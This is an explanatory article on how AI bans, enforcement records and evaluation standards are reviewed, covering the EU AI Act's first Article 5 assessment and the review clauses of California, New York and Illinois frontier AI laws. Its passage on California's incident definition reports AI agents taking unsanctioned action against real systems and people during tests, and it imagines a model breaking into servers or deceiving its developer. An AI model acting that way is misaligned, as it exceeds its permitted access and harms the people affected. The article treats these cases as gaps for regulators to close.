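# Periodic independent review of AI red lists, enforcement performance and evaluation standards

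## What are AI red lists, enforcement records and evaluation standards, and what does reviewing them mean?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly impose heavier duties on companies for riskier uses, but a few forbid some uses outright. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, bans several practices in Article 5, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Bans need an authority that investigates suspected breaches. Regulators and companies also need a way to tell whether a system meets the rules, usually a test or a written technical standard. All of these can become outdated. In a periodic independent review, an outside body checks them at fixed intervals. This body did not write the rules, does not enforce them and does not have to obey them.

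### A ban, a case file and a test

In AI governance, a red line is a forbidden practice or capability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think tank's guide to the bans, most red lines come from non-binding guidelines or self-regulation, and the AI Act is the first law anywhere to set them. Campaigners also use the phrase for bans they want governments to agree on, as in the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines. A "red list" here means all the red lines in one legal instrument. The term is a convenient label and not a settled legal one. The AI Act's review clause, in the European Commission's *Article 112*, uses the phrase "list of prohibited AI practices".

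*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (Smuha, 2025) reprints the EU list's entry on emotion recognition. Nobody may sell, put into service for this purpose or use an AI system that infers people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre that scores its staff for irritation breaks this rule. A market researcher who runs the same software on volunteers watching advertisements at home does not, because Article 5 bans particular uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

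An enforcement record, drawn from case files, covers the cases a regulator opened under a law, the breaches it found, the penalties it imposed and the time it took. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the procedure for cases at the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. The Office supervises, among others, AI systems whose provider also built the general-purpose model they run on. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it may open an investigation, and it must then notify the company. It can demand information, enter premises, seal books and order access to the system. It must send the company its preliminary findings before ruling against it. The case may end with commitments that the Office makes binding, a decision of non-compliance (and perhaps a fine), or a decision to close the case. The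 Office must publish these decisions, including the names of the parties and any penalty.

An evaluation standard is what a system is judged against. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score), a written technical standard, or a prescribed calculation. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which relies on a calculation, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate a selection rate, the share of people the tool passes, for each sex and race or ethnicity category. Each category's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate. If a tool passes 80 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the selection rates are 40% and 20%, and the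 impact ratio for women is 0.5.

### How each of them fails

A red list can be too narrow. The 2024 text of Article 5 did not name apps that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, added bans on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The legislators cited technological and social developments since 2024. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, 22 months after the original list took effect.

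An overly broad ban is harder to spot, because nobody publishes a list of the useful products it kept off the market. The care taken over exceptions gives some idea of the risk. The same legislators had to explain that their ban on intimate images does not cover consensual medical simulations, mammograms or apps for trying on clothes. The ban on social scoring requires equally fine distinctions. *Boundaries Of AI* (Carette, 2026) discusses examples from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Under those guidelines, the ban covers a welfare agency that estimates the likelihood of fraud from unrelated data about claimants, but not a lender that scores creditworthiness from income and expenses. A ban that ignored where the data came from might cover both.

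Weak enforcement can go unnoticed for years, because an empty record can mean either that everyone complies or that nobody checks. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 in the year since the bans took effect, but this is weak evidence of compliance. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly assessment of the list, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on enforcing the bans and describes the designation of national authorities as unfinished. The Forum and Carette both put the start of enforcement a year earlier. Outsiders who cannot establish when a regulator could first act will struggle to judge whether it acted slowly. The published record is also incomplete, because the AI Office's duty to publish the decisions that end its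 investigations does not cover complaints it never investigated.

The New York State Comptroller, an outside auditor, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 and in December 2025 called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller criticised the department's handling of complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate.

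A test fails when its score no longer tracks what it is meant to measure. Developers may tune a system to a benchmark, or the questions may leak into its training data, and the score then improves while the risk stays the same. The New York calculation counts only by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a tool that rejects nearly every applicant over fifty could still produce perfect impact ratios. The audit is also yearly, and a vendor can change the tool the week after it.

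In the EU, a poor standard can do more damage. Smuha explains that a company is presumed to comply with the Act if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard from the EU's recognised standards bodies. If the standard overlooks a danger, the company still keeps the presumption, at least until someone challenges it. Standards can also fail by arriving late, which was one of the reasons the EU gave in 2026 for postponing its duties on high-risk systems.

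### Auditing a company, reviewing a regulator, reviewing a rule

New York uses the word "audit" for two different activities. The yearly bias audit is a type of developer audit, an outside check on whether a company, here an employer and its software vendor, complies with the law. The rule's definition of an independent auditor, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, excludes anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. These conditions protect the auditor's independence from the companies but don't address whether the city department does its work.

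The Comptroller's audit reviewed the department's conduct as a regulator, so it could have found that officials mishandled complaints even if every employer in the city had obeyed the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, and the department has committed to adopting most of the recommendations.

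Neither exercise settles whether Local Law 144 is a good law. A review of the rule itself would examine whether sex and race or ethnicity are enough categories, whether a year is the right interval, and whether the legal definition covers the tools employers now use. Its findings should go to the legislature or, for the details of the calculation, to the department that wrote them. The distinction matters because a bias audit can find no problems with an employer's tool even when the city's regulator opens no cases and the law measures the wrong thing.

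The text of the AI Act separates these activities. The AI Office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor companies. The Commission must evaluate the Office by 2 August 2028, including whether it has enough powers and resources, and must assess the enforcement of the whole Act by August 2031. The Commission also assesses the banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and its reports due from 2028 must cover penalties and technical standards. These reviews are not independent, because the Commission conducts all of them and it also proposed the Act and runs the AI Office.

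### What a clause does to a ban

Suppose that a parliament bans, from 1 January 2027, sales calls in which an AI system imitates the voice of a real person.

The parliament could attach a review clause requiring a minister to report by 1 January 2030 on whether the ban still works. If the report comes late, or if it recommends repeal and parliament has no time to vote, the ban stays in force, because the clause only orders an assessment and changing the law requires a separate decision.

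Under a sunset clause, the ban would lapse on 31 December 2031 unless the parliament renewed it, so delay would end the ban instead of keeping it in place. If the parliament ran out of time, or one party had enough seats to block the vote, the cloned voices could return without anyone having to argue for them in public.

If the parliament also worries that three years is too long to wait, it could add a trigger, an event defined in advance that starts a review before the scheduled date. For example, the law might require a review within 60 days of the hundredth confirmed fraud by cloned voice message, which a ban on calls does not cover. The trigger would bring the review forward without changing the ban. It would depend on someone counting the frauds, and if the regulator keeps the count and enforcement is lax, the early review may never happen.

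Statutes mix these devices. The Commission's power to amend certain parts of the AI Act on its own lasts five years from 1 August 2024. Like a sunset clause, it has an end date, but it renews for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before that date. The yearly review of the banned practices lasts only until this power ends, even though the power does not cover the banned practices.

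### Who can change the list

A reviewer's finding is worth more when someone can act on it quickly, and the AI Act's main lists differ greatly in how quickly that can happen. Article 5 lists banned practices. Annex III covers eight areas and lists specific high-risk uses under each, such as software that ranks job applicants or detects cheating in exams. These uses are lawful as long as the provider manages the risks, documents the system and builds in human oversight.

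The Commission can change the uses in Annex III by delegated act, a binding measure that the Parliament and the Council have empowered it to adopt. To add or modify a use, it must show that the system belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as great a risk as uses already on the list. Article 7 gives eleven criteria for assessing the risk, including how many people the harm could reach and how reversible it would be. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. A change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission cannot add a new area this way, and it has until August 2028 to report on whether one is needed.

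Article 5 can be changed only by a new law, which the European Commission must propose and the Parliament and the Council must agree on. If a yearly assessment revealed a gap, the Commission has committed only to sending them its findings and considering a proposal. A reviewer who wanted to extend the emotion recognition ban from workplaces to shops would therefore need a new law. Adding a new kind of recruitment software to the high-risk uses would require the Commission's agreement and a few months without an objection.

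How long new legislation takes depends partly on luck. The original Act took more than three years from draft to signature, while the Digital Omnibus took under eight months, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to signature on 8 July 2026. The proposal did not change Article 5. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, political groups in the Parliament and several national governments pressed for the new bans on intimate images and abuse material while the bill was already going through. When the next gap in the list appears, there may be no suitable bill to add a ban to.

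The procedure should arguably stay slow. EU law allows delegated acts to amend only the non-essential elements of a law, and a ban backed by fines of up to 7% of turnover is hard to call non-essential. A slow procedure also keeps the Commission from quietly dropping a ban under pressure from industry or a government.

### The cost of looking again

Regular review keeps a list up to date, and the nude-image apps are good evidence that the 2024 list needed it. But opening a law for amendment also lets people seek changes to its other provisions. In July 2026, legislators added two bans and removed none of the original eight, but they postponed the duties on Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. They also softened the duty on companies to train their staff. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they need only take measures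 to support its development. The stated aim was to ease compliance without reducing protection, though people who had counted on the high-risk rules from August 2026 may think the delay did reduce it.

Companies also complain about timing. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties it postponed were due to begin. Firms that had counted on a delay therefore fared better than those that had spent two years paying to prepare for August. Legislators said they brought the law into force so quickly to provide legal certainty, which was sensible with the deadline a week away, but reopening the Act had created the uncertainty. Because the bans in Article 5 are due for assessment every year, a company that has seen one deadline move has some reason to wait before preparing for the next, and the people a ban protects may have to defend it again.

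## What did the EU's first review of its banned AI practices find?

On 20 May 2026 the European Commission published its first yearly assessment of the practices that Article 5 of the AI Act bans. The one potential gap it found was the lack of a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The Parliament and the Council had agreed on 7 May to ban both. For every other practice that governments, companies or campaigners had raised, the Commission either saw no case for a ban or decided to wait for more evidence.

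### What Article 112 requires

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to make this assessment. Once a year, the Commission must assess whether Article 5 or Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, needs amending, and send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether Annex III needs new areas, whether more kinds of AI system should carry transparency duties, and whether supervision could work better. That report must also cover penalties, technical standards, the budgets and staff of national authorities, and the number of companies entering the market. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on the whole Act and consider whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency.

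Legislators postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 but did not change these review dates. The 2028 report will therefore cover the first eight months of the rules for Annex III systems, instead of the first two years. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on the day the report is due.

The yearly assessment of banned practices lasts only as long as the Commission's power to amend Annex III, which Article 97 grants for renewable five-year periods. The Commission must report on the power by about the start of November 2028, and the Parliament or the Council can stop the first renewal by objecting by about the start of May 2029. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, which would end the yearly assessment.

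The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), made this slightly less clear by giving the Commission further powers under Article 97, with a separate five-year period that began on 27 July 2026. Article 112 does not specify which of the two periods the yearly assessment follows. The natural reading is that it follows the older one, because that period covers Annex III.

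Article 112 also requires the AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for these reviews, without defining either adjective. The Commission must take account of the views of the Parliament, the Council and the national representatives on the AI Board, but it does not have to bring in an outside reviewer or answer each proposal it receives. It based the first report on questions to national governments, a public consultation and a search of incident databases.

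The report was due in August 2025. That June, the journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act’s first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* that the Commission had postponed it to the autumn because the rules on general-purpose AI were more urgent. It did not come out that autumn either. By March 2026 the Commission was promising it for April, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. It came out more than nine months late, and there is no consequence under Article 112 for missing the deadline.

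### Two conditions for reopening the list

For Annex III the Act supplies criteria for adding and removing uses. It supplies none for Article 5, so the European Commission inferred its own from the purpose of the law. It would see a need to review the bans only if at least two conditions held together:

- A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and no existing ban covers it.
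- A gap remains even after counting all the other EU laws that apply to the practice.

The Commission also wanted "substantial evidence", and it reserved bans for practices that are especially harmful and abusive.

The second condition accounts for most exclusions. EU law already regulates privacy, consumer contracts, online platforms, medical devices and cybersecurity, so an existing law will usually cover an objectionable use of AI. The Commission conceded that this coverage can be misleading, because other laws address a problem from different angles, with different means of enforcement, and may leave part of the risk untouched. It did not explain how much remaining risk would justify a ban.

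Both conditions concern adding bans. Under Article 112, the Commission must assess the need for "amendment", which could also mean narrowing or dropping a ban, but it set no test for that. It noted that most respondents to its consultation had not asked for any ban to be removed. A company that had shelved a harmless product because of a badly drafted prohibition could have made its case only in a free-text answer.

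### What governments and the public answered

The Commission consulted national governments through subgroups of the AI Board. When the subgroup on prohibitions met on 13 May 2025, most of the governments present saw no need to change Article 5. Nine confirmed this by email, and the subgroup's two observers gave similar answers. They thought it was too early to judge because the bans had applied for three months, no authority could yet enforce them, and there were no cases to learn from. One government suggested banning AI systems for developing or spreading malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws probably covered such systems.

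The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025. It dealt mainly with the high-risk rules but included several questions about the two lists. It drew 547 responses, 409 of them on behalf of organisations. Companies sent 150, associations 93, civil society organisations 56, and universities and research institutes 18. Slightly more than 10% of all respondents, or about 55 to 60, proposed new bans.

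The Commission reported that "a significant number" of respondents considered the current list sufficient. According to a footnote, it counted everyone who had not commented on the question as holding that view. An insurer that answered only the questions about insurance would have been counted as satisfied with the ban on social scoring. The Commission did not say how many respondents skipped the question. If none did, one in ten wanted a longer list, but if 400 did, more than one in three of those who answered wanted one. The Commission also assessed the proposals by their content, so the flawed count did less harm than it might have.

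Respondents asked for bans on AI in migration management, on cloned voices in consumer products and on AI-generated personas for political messages. The Commission listed all three as examples of suggestions that did not appear to meet the threshold, and gave no separate reasons for any of them.

The Commission gave more attention to emotion recognition, which is banned in workplaces and education and counts as high-risk elsewhere. Several respondents wanted the ban extended to other sensitive settings, such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for this because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. But those rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can produce that evidence before then. It would have been fairer to ask for evidence of harm from existing systems.

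Others raised concerns about products built to be addictive and about dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The Commission's answer to these concerns was more convincing. The Act already bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities when this causes significant harm, and consumer law and the EU's Digital Services Act apply whether or not a product uses AI. The Commission promised to keep monitoring both problems.

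### Sorting 3,791 incidents

The third source was the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a free database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It uses AI to collect reports of harm, mostly from the news. The European Commission took all 3,791 incidents reported between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025 and sorted them into six groups. It set four of them aside:

- incidents outside the scope of the AI Act;
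- incidents that the rules for regulated products would probably address;
- incidents that the transparency rules would probably address, such as unlabelled deepfakes;
- hypothetical risks that had not yet harmed anyone.

The other two groups held incidents that might fall under Article 5 or Annex III.

Almost half of all the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy or copyright. About 10% concerned regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving cars. The Commission selected around 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents, for closer review. Two thirds of these, about 750, involved practices that Article 5 already bans or that were close enough to raise the question of whether it applies. They made up one in five of all incidents in the database for those seventeen months.

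The report gives no further figures. Some of the 750 appeared to fall under existing bans, such as the one on emotion recognition at work. For others, the Commission had too little information to decide. "A considerable number" resembled banned practices in their effects but were not clearly covered. The Commission said it avoided precise proportions because the database offers only brief summaries, which often do not allow exact classification. That is a reasonable ground for giving ranges but a weaker one for giving no figures at all, and the Commission could have published the list of incidents with the group it had assigned to each. Outsiders can download the same 3,791 incidents but cannot check the sorting, and next year's readers will have no baseline for judging whether any of these practices has become more common.

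The database also over-represents harm that makes the news. Newspapers will report on fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, but they are less likely to hear of a welfare office that scores claimants on unrelated data, since the claimants themselves may not know. The Commission acknowledged that the records are incomplete and unverified, and that many of the incidents happened outside Europe. A search of this kind can turn up a harm that the law has missed, but finding no reports of a practice is poor evidence that the practice is rare.

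### One gap and a list of things to watch

The incident search found many reports of AI systems that produce nude or sexually explicit images of real people, including children. The Commission checked these reports against the two closest bans. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social situation. The Commission concluded that neither applies because both require the AI to cause harm by influencing the person's behaviour. A system that undresses a photograph severely harms the person pictured, but does not do so by influencing how they behave.

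This satisfied the first condition. The second was whether other EU laws left a gap, and the report doesn't discuss that for these images, although the Commission had used the same condition to set aside the malware proposal. The omission matters because making such images can already be a crime, as EU legislators acknowledged when they adopted the ban, citing directives of 2011 on child sexual abuse and 2024 on violence against women. The Commission never showed that there was a gap, but there probably was one, because criminal law is mostly aimed at the person who makes or shares an image, while Article 5 can also reach the company that sells the tool.

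The Commission was more cautious about scams. The bans on manipulation and exploitation might already cover an AI system that imitates a relative's voice to extract money, if the financial harm is significant and the system plausibly caused it. National authorities must decide case by case how much money counts as significant, and the Commission wanted to see their decisions before judging whether the list needs another entry.

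The Commission also proposed no changes to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, although around 20% of respondents proposed additions. The uses it flagged but did not add included tenant screening, debt collection, motor and home insurance, political disinformation, official decisions on firearms licences, and therapy and companion chatbots, which both a government and members of the public had raised. *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, a newsletter article (Smith, 2026), gave the headline finding as "no amendments are needed yet". That is a fair summary of what the Commission proposed, but it omits the gap the Commission recorded in Article 5.

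The Commission was cautious because enforcement of the bans had not begun and its own guidelines on high-risk systems were unfinished. Although the bans had already applied for more than fifteen months, it wrote that a more substantive evaluation of Article 5 would be possible only once they had applied for at least a year and common problems had begun to emerge.

The lack of enforcement hindered only part of the review. Until an authority opens cases, nobody can tell how well a ban works, how companies argue their way around it or what a phrase like "significant harm" means in practice. But finding harmful practices that no ban covers does not depend on such cases. The Commission had none when it found the gap on intimate images by comparing news reports with the text of the law, and it could have examined more of the other proposals in the same way.

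### A ban that was already on its way

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Council was the first to add the ban to the Digital Omnibus, in its negotiating mandate of March 2026. The Council's ban focused on "nudifier" apps and abuse material, and the Parliament proposed an equivalent ban the same month. The later dates below come mainly from a timeline by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

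| Date | The review | The new ban |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | Incident search ends | |
| 18 July 2025 | Public consultation closes | |
| August 2025 | Report falls due | |
| 19 November 2025 | | Commission proposes the Omnibus without a ban |
| 13 March 2026 | | Council adopts its mandate, with a ban |
| 26 March 2026 | | Parliament adopts its position, with a ban |
| 7 May 2026 | | Parliament and Council reach a provisional agreement |
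| 20 May 2026 | Commission publishes its report | |
| 16 June 2026 | | Parliament votes for the Omnibus |
| 29 June 2026 | | Council adopts the Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | | Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | | Ban starts to apply |

The negotiators had settled the ban two weeks before the report was published, so the published report cannot have led to it. Governments were discussing new prohibitions by late February, when Finland objected that adding them could complicate and delay the Omnibus and make the law less predictable. Its comments appear in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compilation of national positions. There was also plenty of pressure for a ban from other sources. The law firm Paul, Weiss cites as context the formal investigations by the Commission, two British regulators and the Irish data protection authority into sexualised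 AI images, such as those made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

The Commission's work may still have helped before it was published. Bertuzzi reported that in March 2026 the Commission wrote to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the Parliament, that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. That answered a legal question the negotiators had to settle, since they would not have needed a new ban if the existing ones had sufficed. But lawmakers and governments were already pushing for a new ban when the letter became known. The final law mentions the duty to keep Article 5 under review but does not cite the report.

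If the report had come out in the autumn of 2025, the Commission might have recorded the gap first and then closed it in its own November proposal. It already had the material on nude deepfakes by then, since the consultation had closed in July and the incident search covered nothing after May. It is impossible to know whether the Commission would have reached the same conclusion at that point, because the public argument over these images may have sharpened its reading of the law.

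Parts of the report were out of date by May 2026. The European Commission recorded governments' views from May 2025, when most saw no need to change Article 5. Ten months later the same governments, acting through the Council, had asked for a new ban. The report mentions the Omnibus only in a footnote on the dates for high-risk systems, which describes the proposal as still under negotiation. A Portuguese government summary, digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), describes the report as referring to the agreement of 7 May, but the text that the Commission sent to the Council does not mention it.

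The Commission was also assessing its own law while its amendments to that law were before the Parliament. When it acknowledged a gap in Article 5, it was admitting that its November proposal had missed something, but both institutions had agreed on the remedy by then, so it had little to lose. Self-review most clearly affected the report's timing. The Commission delayed the report for more urgent work, and an outside body with no other task would have had less reason to do so.

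### What the new ban covers

The ban on intimate images also covers realistic video and audio, and depictions of an identifiable person in sexually explicit activity. It applies to selling a system, putting it into service and using it, unless the person shown has given explicit consent. According to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), the entry on child sexual abuse material allows for a defence known in national laws as "without right", which can protect material with a medical or scientific purpose. The European Union's legislators also wanted to protect both police investigations and tests of whether an AI system can produce such material.

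Most image generators can produce nudity if nothing stops them, so legislators had to decide when a company is responsible. A company breaches the ban if its system is meant to produce the forbidden material, as a nudifier app is. It also breaches the ban if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. For example, if a general image generator has no filters and teenagers can make a nude image of a classmate from a photograph with a simple request, the company is in breach, regardless of what it says in its advertising. If someone has to retrain the model to get around working filters, the company has probably done enough, and the person who retrained it to make the images is breaking the law.

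Users are liable only if they set out to make the forbidden material. The ban does not cover editing an existing intimate picture, for instance to improve the contrast, as long as the edit exposes nothing more and does not change the sexual activity shown. Cuatrecasas notes that the final text describes the conditions for the ban in more detail than either the Council or the Parliament had proposed.

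What counts as "adequate" will need monitoring. The legislators explain that safeguards are adequate if they keep up with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of it. Filters that meet this standard in December 2026 may fall short two years later, even if the law stays the same. Most of the older bans only name a practice, but this one depends partly on a technical judgement that has to be updated as the technology changes.

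### The second report

The legislators gave the new ban no review clause of its own and did not amend Article 112. The ban is part of Article 5, so the yearly assessment covers it. The Commission scheduled the next assessment for 2026 but did not appear to have published it by early October. If the Commission publishes it in 2026, it will have almost nothing to report on the new ban, which starts to apply four weeks before the year ends.

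The second assessment should have a little more evidence on the older bans. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that enforcement started on 2 August, so a report at the end of the year could draw on five months of it. The Commission has asked national authorities to consider, from their own cases, whether Article 5 deals adequately with malicious uses of AI. It also promised to coordinate data collection before the second assessment, especially on the practices it had flagged. It had also hoped to learn from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under an authority's supervision, but the Omnibus has since given countries until 2 August 2027 to open them.

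## What review duties and expiry dates do AI laws outside the EU contain?

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. Each law requires a state body to report every year on whether some or all of the text needs updating. None requires an outside reviewer for the law itself, and in New York and Illinois the agency that carries out the law also reviews it. The first report, California's, is due by 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet on what legislators do with the findings.

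The three laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer trains such models and, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The laws mainly require companies to disclose information, so a review of them covers who must disclose and what. They contain no red list like Article 5 of the EU's AI Act.

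| Law | What is reviewed | How often | By whom | Is the reviewer independent? | If no review takes place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Three definitions that decide which companies the law covers | Yearly, first by 1 January 2027 | Department of Technology | Partly: it does not enforce the law but belongs to the state government | No stated consequence |
| New York RAISE Act | The whole act | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | The office that implements the act | No | No stated consequence |
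| Illinois SB 315 | The whole act | Yearly, first by 1 January 2029 | The state emergency management agency, which administers the act, with the Attorney General | No | No stated consequence |
| Illinois SB 315 (developer audit) | A large developer's compliance | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | An auditor whom the developer hires | Of the developer's finances, yes, but the developer chooses and pays | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
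| All three laws | The developer's own safety framework | At least yearly | The developer | No | Possible penalty if the developer breaks a promise in its framework |

### California's three definitions

AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains the narrowest of the three review clauses. The Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation.

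A fixed computing threshold can end up covering too many models or too few. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, put the average growth in training computation between 2010 and 2024 at four to five times a year. At four times a year, a developer whose largest model used a sixteenth of the threshold would reach it in two years, perhaps with a model that was by then unremarkable. But if better methods let someone match today's strongest models with a tenth of the computation, a dangerous model could stay below the threshold.

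The Department must weigh several considerations that conflict with each other. It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and adopt a federal definition where that is consistent with the purposes of the California law. It must also hear from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and prefer definitions that a company can apply before training starts, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A computing threshold is simple, and a company can apply it before training by estimating how much computation it will use. A threshold based on a model's capabilities might track danger better, but nobody can be sure whether a model meets it until the model exists.

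The law requires no such review of its other definitions. For instance, companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts as one only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone would probably not count, unless it had also deceived its developer in a dangerous way or caused more than $1 billion in damage. Such a case is plausible. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. They also cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found that SB 53 doesn't require companies to report near misses and has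 no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. The Department could raise these gaps in its report, but the clause doesn't require it to.

New York and Illinois use the same threshold figures as California. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. If California raised its threshold to 10²⁷ on the Department's advice, a developer could no longer be covered by the California law but still be subject to the other two. Officials in New York and Illinois have no duty to consider the California reviewers' findings.

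### The agency in charge reviews its own law

New York's clause is broader. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services implements the law and reports on it each year. The report must include "recommended updates to this article, if any", as well as information about safety incidents and relevant developments. It goes to the governor, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the senior members from both parties on two committees, so a governor cannot easily keep an unwelcome recommendation from the opposition.

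Illinois uses nearly the same wording. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the task to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Attorney General. The agency receives incident reports, collects fees from developers to cover its costs and can penalise companies that fail to register. Only the Attorney General can sue over the more serious breaches. Both offices therefore help to review a law they enforce.

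There are good reasons to ask the agency in charge. It sees confidential incident reports and developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which an outside reviewer might never obtain. It also knows which provisions cause trouble. An agency will probably be candid about gaps in its powers, because the usual remedy is to give it more power. It has less reason to report its own poor performance, such as taking eight months to open an incident file.

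The words "if any" weaken both clauses further. An agency can comply by publishing the incident figures and recommending nothing, even if it never considered whether the law works. Neither clause requires the agency to consult anyone outside government or to explain why it rejected a proposed change. California's clause is narrower but requires more of the Department, which has to assess recent evidence and take listed considerations into account.

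Two of the three reviewers are agencies that carry out the law they review. The sample is small, and Illinois modelled its act in significant part on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The clauses may be similar only because drafters copied a text that had already passed.

### Illinois audits developers

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits of developers, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. The December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that the governor signed the final version on 27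 March 2026. That version replaced the whole text and dropped the audit but kept the yearly report on the law.

In Illinois, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material deviations, the developer's internal controls and the audit methods. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

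The audit covers Section 10 of the act, which deals with the framework, the published reports on new models and false statements about risk. It doesn't cover the Section 15 duty to report safety incidents. It also reveals little about the quality of the company's safety tests. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 80% on a multiple-choice biology test. An auditor can establish that the company ran the test and acted on the score. The act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the test measures the ability to make a weapon, or whether 80% is the right threshold.

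The one state that requires audits of developers also requires a review of its own law, but the audit duty is much stricter. A developer that skips its audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, while the act states no penalty for an agency that skips its yearly report. The act also sets out in some detail what the audit must contain and requires the auditor to sign it, but describes the review of the law only as "recommended updates to this Act".

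The audits could at least supply evidence for that review. If three out of four auditors reported that nobody could tell what a duty required, the agency would have a strong case for redrafting it. But the act doesn't require the agency to use the audits, and it sets no deadline for completing them, so few may be complete when the agency's first report falls due on 1 January 2029. The agency may also see only part of the auditors' findings, because the act gives it access to the audit report "with redactions". However, another provision protects unredacted copies in the agency's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected it to hold some.

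### Colorado rewrote its law before it applied

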